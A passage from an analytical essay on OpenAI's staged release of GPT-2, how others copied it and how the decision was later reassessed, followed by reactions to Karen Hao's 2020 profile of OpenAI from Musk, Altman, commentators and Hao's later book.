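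Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, were not persuaded. On 22 August they released a full-size model, two days after OpenAI wrote that nobody had publicly done so. It performed slightly worse than the original on most tests but better than OpenAI's 774-million version. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing, most of it wasted on later attempts that turned out worse than their first. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. In September, researchers at the software company Salesforce published a model with 1.6 billion parameters that let users specify the style of text they wanted. The lack of such control had been one reason to think GPT-2 ill-suited to propaganda.

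Other groups held back. The start-up Hugging Face had trained its own GPT-2 and promised not to release a bigger version until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues. NVIDIA published the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model but kept the trained model private. Cameron attributed NVIDIA's decision to fear of bad press. OpenAI benefits from that interpretation, but it is plausible, and it means the fuss over GPT-2 had some of the effect on other labs that OpenAI wanted.

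Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that without it, a malicious person could have downloaded a comparable model four to seven months earlier. Nobody has pointed to serious misuse after the copies appeared, so it's hard to name any harm that the delay prevented.

OpenAI prompted some of the copying by restricting access to GPT-2. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had asked for access and was offered only a restricted demonstration of a smaller version. The team wanted to study how to detect fake news, so between April and late May it built its own system, Grover. Readers found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda, and a modified version of the system could detect such text. The team held back its largest model at first, then published it in September, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2.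 The Brown students had also originally wanted to study GPT-2 but failed to get access.

Cohen argued that by keeping models from researchers, OpenAI slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Shevlane doubts that access always helps defenders more than attackers, since a detector is of little use unless websites pay to run it and users accept it. But he agrees that OpenAI weakened its own policy on GPT-2 by involving so few outsiders. The academic report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. Such a board would also have spared OpenAI the complaint that it had favoured reporters over scientists.

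### How the judgement has changed

OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with GPT-3 in 2020. It kept the model on its own computers and let outsiders use it through an interface, or API. In a later submission to the US government, OpenAI repeated two of the reasons it had given at the time: selling access would help pay for its research, and it could respond to misuse, which it could not do once anyone could download a model. According to Shevlane, the API also made it easier to involve outside researchers, and GPT-3 cost about ten times as much to train as GPT-2, which made it harder to copy.

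The API therefore dealt with several weaknesses that GPT-2 had exposed. But it also let OpenAI profit from withholding a model, which made its motives for doing so harder to separate than in 2019. OpenAI made no money by withholding GPT-2 and gave the full model away after nine months, which counts against Leahy's first suspicion.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release, and that serious study of a model's social effects can take weeks to years. It also describes how staged release can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the model itself, and someone leaked the model 12 days later.

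Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing forecasts of AI risk to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Clark still supported the announcement's call for governments to monitor AI's capabilities and effects, Willison notes, but he had become much warier of giving them power they would not give back.

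OpenAI's own reassessment, in March 2025, was more critical. The company wrote that people who expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap can prepare only by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It now saw progress as continuous and preferred to release systems and learn from their use. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared what it learned each time, so the release was an early example of the approach the company now favoured. He wrote that none of the caution over GPT-2 had rested on expecting a sudden leap.

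The earlier evidence mostly supports Brundage. Cameron argued for starting early because progress was fast and getting faster, which does not require a sudden leap. OpenAI is right that its staff were practising for more powerful systems, as Clark said openly in 2019, but gradual change can also be a good reason to practise. But Brundage overstates how far OpenAI planned the steps, since it had not announced any in February.

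He was more worried about what the new account would justify. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which the company should "just keep shipping" unless people who raise concerns have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. GPT-2 is a poor precedent for such a rule, because in February 2019 OpenAI had no evidence that misuse would be rare. It learned this by releasing small versions first and watching what people did with them.

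## How OpenAI and others reacted to the article

### Musk's three tweets

Elon Musk responded on Twitter within hours, on the night of Monday 17 February. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns that all A.I. must be regulated, even at Tesla* (2020) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "should be more open imo" and that all organisations developing advanced AI should be regulated, "including Tesla". In another tweet he said that his confidence in Dario Amodei, OpenAI's research director, "for safety is not high". Asked whether national governments or a global body such as the United Nations should regulate AI, he answered "both", according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk* (2020).

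Musk had resigned as OpenAI's co-chair two years earlier. OpenAI said at the time that he was avoiding a conflict with his work at Tesla, and Musk later added that he "didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do". He had also been one of its largest donors. According to documents from the 2026 trial, he gave $38,191,066 between 2016 and 2020 (Big Technology, *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*). That is about 28% of the $137 million in cash donations that OpenAI says it received.

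Some of the coverage made Musk look closer to OpenAI than he was. Holmes, in *Elon Musk just criticized the artificial intelligence company he helped found*, dated his departure to February 2019, a month before OpenAI announced its capped-profit structure. He had left in February 2018, so he had not watched the change from inside.

Musk's call for openness is also hard to reconcile with his private emails. In 2016 he answered "Yup" when Sutskever proposed that OpenAI become less open as AI got closer. In December 2018, by OpenAI's account, he told the lab to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". Hao blamed the pressure for funding for much of what had gone wrong, and Musk had added to that pressure 14 months before he endorsed her criticism. Readers in 2020 couldn't have known this, because the emails became public only during his later legal fight with OpenAI. He may still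 have been right that OpenAI should be more open, but his tweet does little to independently confirm the profile.

Musk's remark about Amodei was based even less on Hao's reporting. Inverse noted that she had been fairly positive about Amodei's intentions, and Musk gave no reason for singling him out. The remark also became broader as others repeated it. *OpenAI under fire* described it as a lack of trust in the company's leadership, although Musk had named only Amodei.

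### Altman's email to the staff

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Holmes asked for comment. Altman responded in an email to employees, parts of which Hao published five years later in the excerpt from *Empire of AI*.

Altman called the article "clearly bad" but accepted as fair Hao's criticism that people's perception of OpenAI differed from the reality, which was the profile's central claim. He made this concession in a message to his own staff, where he had no obvious reason to flatter her, so it is more credible than a polite public statement would have been.

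He proposed to address the gap by adjusting OpenAI's messaging. If the lab had good reasons for keeping more of its work confidential, explaining them to the public could have been an honest remedy. But new messaging could also make OpenAI sound more faithful to its founding promises without changing anything Hao had described.

Altman next suggested that OpenAI could present its API as a form of openness. API users can study a model's answers but can't examine its parameters, and the company can withdraw their access at any time. Most people who read the founders' 2015 promise to share their research and code would not have expected these limits.

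Altman's idea had a precedent, though. In 2016, Sutskever had explained OpenAI's name to Musk in terms of sharing the benefits of AI, and an API does spread those benefits to anyone who can pay. But OpenAI later told the US government that it offered GPT-3 through an API to earn income and to be able to stop misuse, and both depend on the company keeping the model to itself. An API can widen access while withholding the model, and OpenAI has emphasised different sides of this to different audiences.

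Altman also told employees that the company was investigating who had leaked internal documents to Hao. This confirms that she had real documents as well as interviews. Most companies would look into such a leak, so the investigation doesn't prove much about OpenAI's culture. Still, the people who had asked Hao for anonymity, some because they feared retaliation, were right to expect that their employer would try to find out who had talked.

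Finally, Altman wanted to find a way to defend the team publicly, but not immediately. Musk had just attacked one of its members by name to millions of followers, and staff might reasonably have wanted a faster reply. But a quarrel with a famous co-founder would have drawn many more readers to the profile.

Altman conceded in the email that a gap existed, but that doesn't settle whether Hao was right that competition and the need for money had caused it. The concession also doesn't extend to her individual findings, such as the unannounced research project or the link between pay and the charter. Because Hao chose which parts of the email to publish, readers can't tell whether he objected elsewhere in it to particular passages in the article.

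### Hao's later retelling, and three years without access

Hao described the email again at a public event in London in May 2026, and Cadwalladr (2026) published an edited version of the conversation in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*. Hao said that Altman's message was "basically like" an admission that the article was bad and was "going to affect our fundraising". By her account, Altman told employees to keep their heads down, do good work and "prove this reporter wrong", and to avoid a public fight that would give the profile "more oxygen".

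In both versions, Altman calls the article bad and puts off a public response. Only the 2026 version mentions the fundraising and the wish to prove Hao wrong. It leaves out his admission that the criticism was fair, the plan for the API and the leak investigation. It portrays him as more defensive and more worried about money than the earlier version does.

Hao was speaking from memory when she mentioned fundraising and signalled that she was paraphrasing, so the 2025 text is the safer guide to what Altman wrote. If he did write the remark, it would be valuable evidence that OpenAI's chief executive judged criticism partly by its possible effect on investment. But it supports Hao's thesis so well that one would expect her to have quoted it in 2025. She may have been drawing on a part of the email that she had not published, or giving her own sense of what worried him.

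OpenAI refused to speak to Hao for three years, which alarmed her at first. She told Cadwalladr that she was early in her career and wondered whether she had misunderstood her job. Her mentors told her not to play "the access game" and to look for another way to report on the company.

Cadwalladr thought that losing access was probably the best thing that could have happened to Hao, since technology companies feed information to reporters who repeat the story the companies want told. This seems partly right, but the loss also had a drawback for readers, because a reporter who can't interview the leadership depends more on people who have left or who are unhappy enough to break the rules. Hao said of her later book that OpenAI's absence made it harder to reflect the company's perspective accurately.

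### How outsiders judged the profile

Several people who worked on the risks of advanced AI thought Hao had been unfair. In an online discussion that week, one commenter accused her of stabbing OpenAI in the back after failing to find any weak points. Others cited Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who had led the field's main American professional society and had criticised OpenAI before. He thought the article had the tone of a hit piece but no revelation to justify it.

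He was right that Hao had not uncovered a crime or a dangerous experiment, but she was claiming that OpenAI behaved differently from how it described itself. A pattern of ordinary facts can establish that, even if none of them is scandalous. Altman had privately conceded her point, which her critics could not have known. Their complaint about tone is harder to dismiss, because a reader could accept every fact in the profile and still think "obsessed" too strong a word for OpenAI's secrecy.

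Another commenter in the discussion complained that most replies had ignored the profile's strong points, and set out two. The first was that the name OpenAI will lead people to expect openness, whatever the lab has since written in its charter, because most people will never read the charter. The second was that OpenAI hyped its work. The commenter agreed with the decision to hold back GPT-2 but not with how OpenAI had communicated it. As a further example, the commenter cited the announcement of Microsoft's investment, in which OpenAI wrote that the two companies would develop a computing platform "which will scale to AGI", without qualifying the claim with "we hope" or "attempt".

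That example is good because it doesn't depend on anonymous sources or guesses about motive. Nobody in 2019 knew what hardware AGI would need, but the sentence was a promise to provide it. A third person replied that people made the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM's medical software and self-driving cars, though they conceded that this didn't excuse OpenAI. The comparison weakens any suggestion that OpenAI was unusually boastful. But matching the industry's habits was not much of a defence, because OpenAI had asked the public to trust it more than an ordinary company.

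The participants also disagreed about what to do next. One argued for warning others about Hao, partly because journalists would write more charitably if they lost invitations and information after an uncharitable article. Another suspected that an editor had made the headline and tone harsher, and asked people not to single out the author. OpenAI's three-year silence was the kind of penalty the first participant had in mind. Journalists can incur such a penalty for accurate but unwelcome reporting as well as for unfair reporting, and in this case the company's chief executive had called the main criticism fair.

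Outside that community, the response was friendlier to Hao. The Next Web recommended the article and compared the charter to a religious text that followers can twist to suit a new need, in this case revenue. It also noted that Hao had stopped short of dismissing OpenAI's humanitarian mission. *OpenAI*, a satirical poem on the website of New York University's computer science department, mocked the lab's wish to be "the world's ultimate saver".

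The newsletter piece *OpenAI under fire* took a middle position. It credited the lab with several important breakthroughs and welcomed the prospect of employees and investors profiting from them. It objected to the lab's secrecy and exaggeration, arguing that other people need shared knowledge to build useful applications and that inflated claims eventually cause a backlash. This view is easier to defend than either Hao's harshest lines or the charge that she had written a hit piece, because it doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's leaders were sincere.

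### *Empire of AI*

Hao's book *Empire of AI* came out on 20 May 2025. It draws on interviews with more than 260 people, according to Big Think, and compares OpenAI to a colonial empire that extracts resources and labour in the name of progress. The profile gave her a head start on OpenAI's history, but the book's argument came from her reporting in 2020 and 2021 on communities, many of them in poorer countries, that bore the burdens of AI and saw few of its benefits. She first planned a book about the whole industry, and put OpenAI at the centre after the company released ChatGPT.

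She gave that account in an interview with Mashable, republished as Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025). In it she also said that OpenAI had at first agreed to cooperate, although she had warned the company that she would be critical. During almost six months of negotiations, she held back from contacting employees directly and began to wonder whether the company was using the offer to limit whom she approached. When she started emailing people anyway, OpenAI withdrew. Hao guesses that her emails annoyed the company and that it had other authors to choose from. OpenAI could also have reread the profile and decided that it had little to gain.

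By then Hao had become more critical of OpenAI. She told Big Think that she used to think it had begun with good intentions and gone wrong, but now believed that Musk and Altman had wanted from the start to replace Google as the dominant force in AI. This conflicts with the profile's theory that pressure for money eroded OpenAI's ideals, because it implies that those ideals were never sincere. The founders' emails show that they badly wanted to beat Google, but not that their stated reason, a fear of what Google might do with AGI, was false.

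Hao's view of the GPT-2 decision later became more favourable to OpenAI. She now attributes the decision to withhold the model to employees who sincerely feared that AI could kill everyone and wanted time to make it safe. She says colleagues who were more optimistic about AI resented being criticised for a caution they had never shared. Her account fits the evidence that some staff were really worried, although the fears they described to Shevlane were about fake news and elections, not extinction.

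Shortly before publication, Altman posted on X that "some books" were coming out about him and OpenAI, and that the company had taken part in only two, by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. He wrote that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but that those two authors were trying to. He did not name Hao or give an example of such twisting. The post prompted many journalists to contact her, roughly the kind of attention he had tried to avoid in 2020.

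Altman had recommended Hagey's book, *The Optimist*, over Hao's *Empire of AI* and had praised Hagey for trying to get things right, but her account of him was also unflattering. Transformer's *Book Review* covered both books and concluded that they portray a leader with "a concerning habit of dishonesty, deception, and manipulation".

Hao told Big Think that OpenAI "has not responded at all" to the book. She suspected the company of trying to bury it under a steady supply of press releases, but a company that size would be issuing them anyway. In November 2025, after the writer Andy Masley and others had checked her figures, Hao acknowledged that a unit conversion error in the book had led her to overstate a Chilean data centre's water use by a factor of 1,000. The error weakens part of her case about AI's environmental impact but does not affect her account of the 2020 profile or Altman's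 email.
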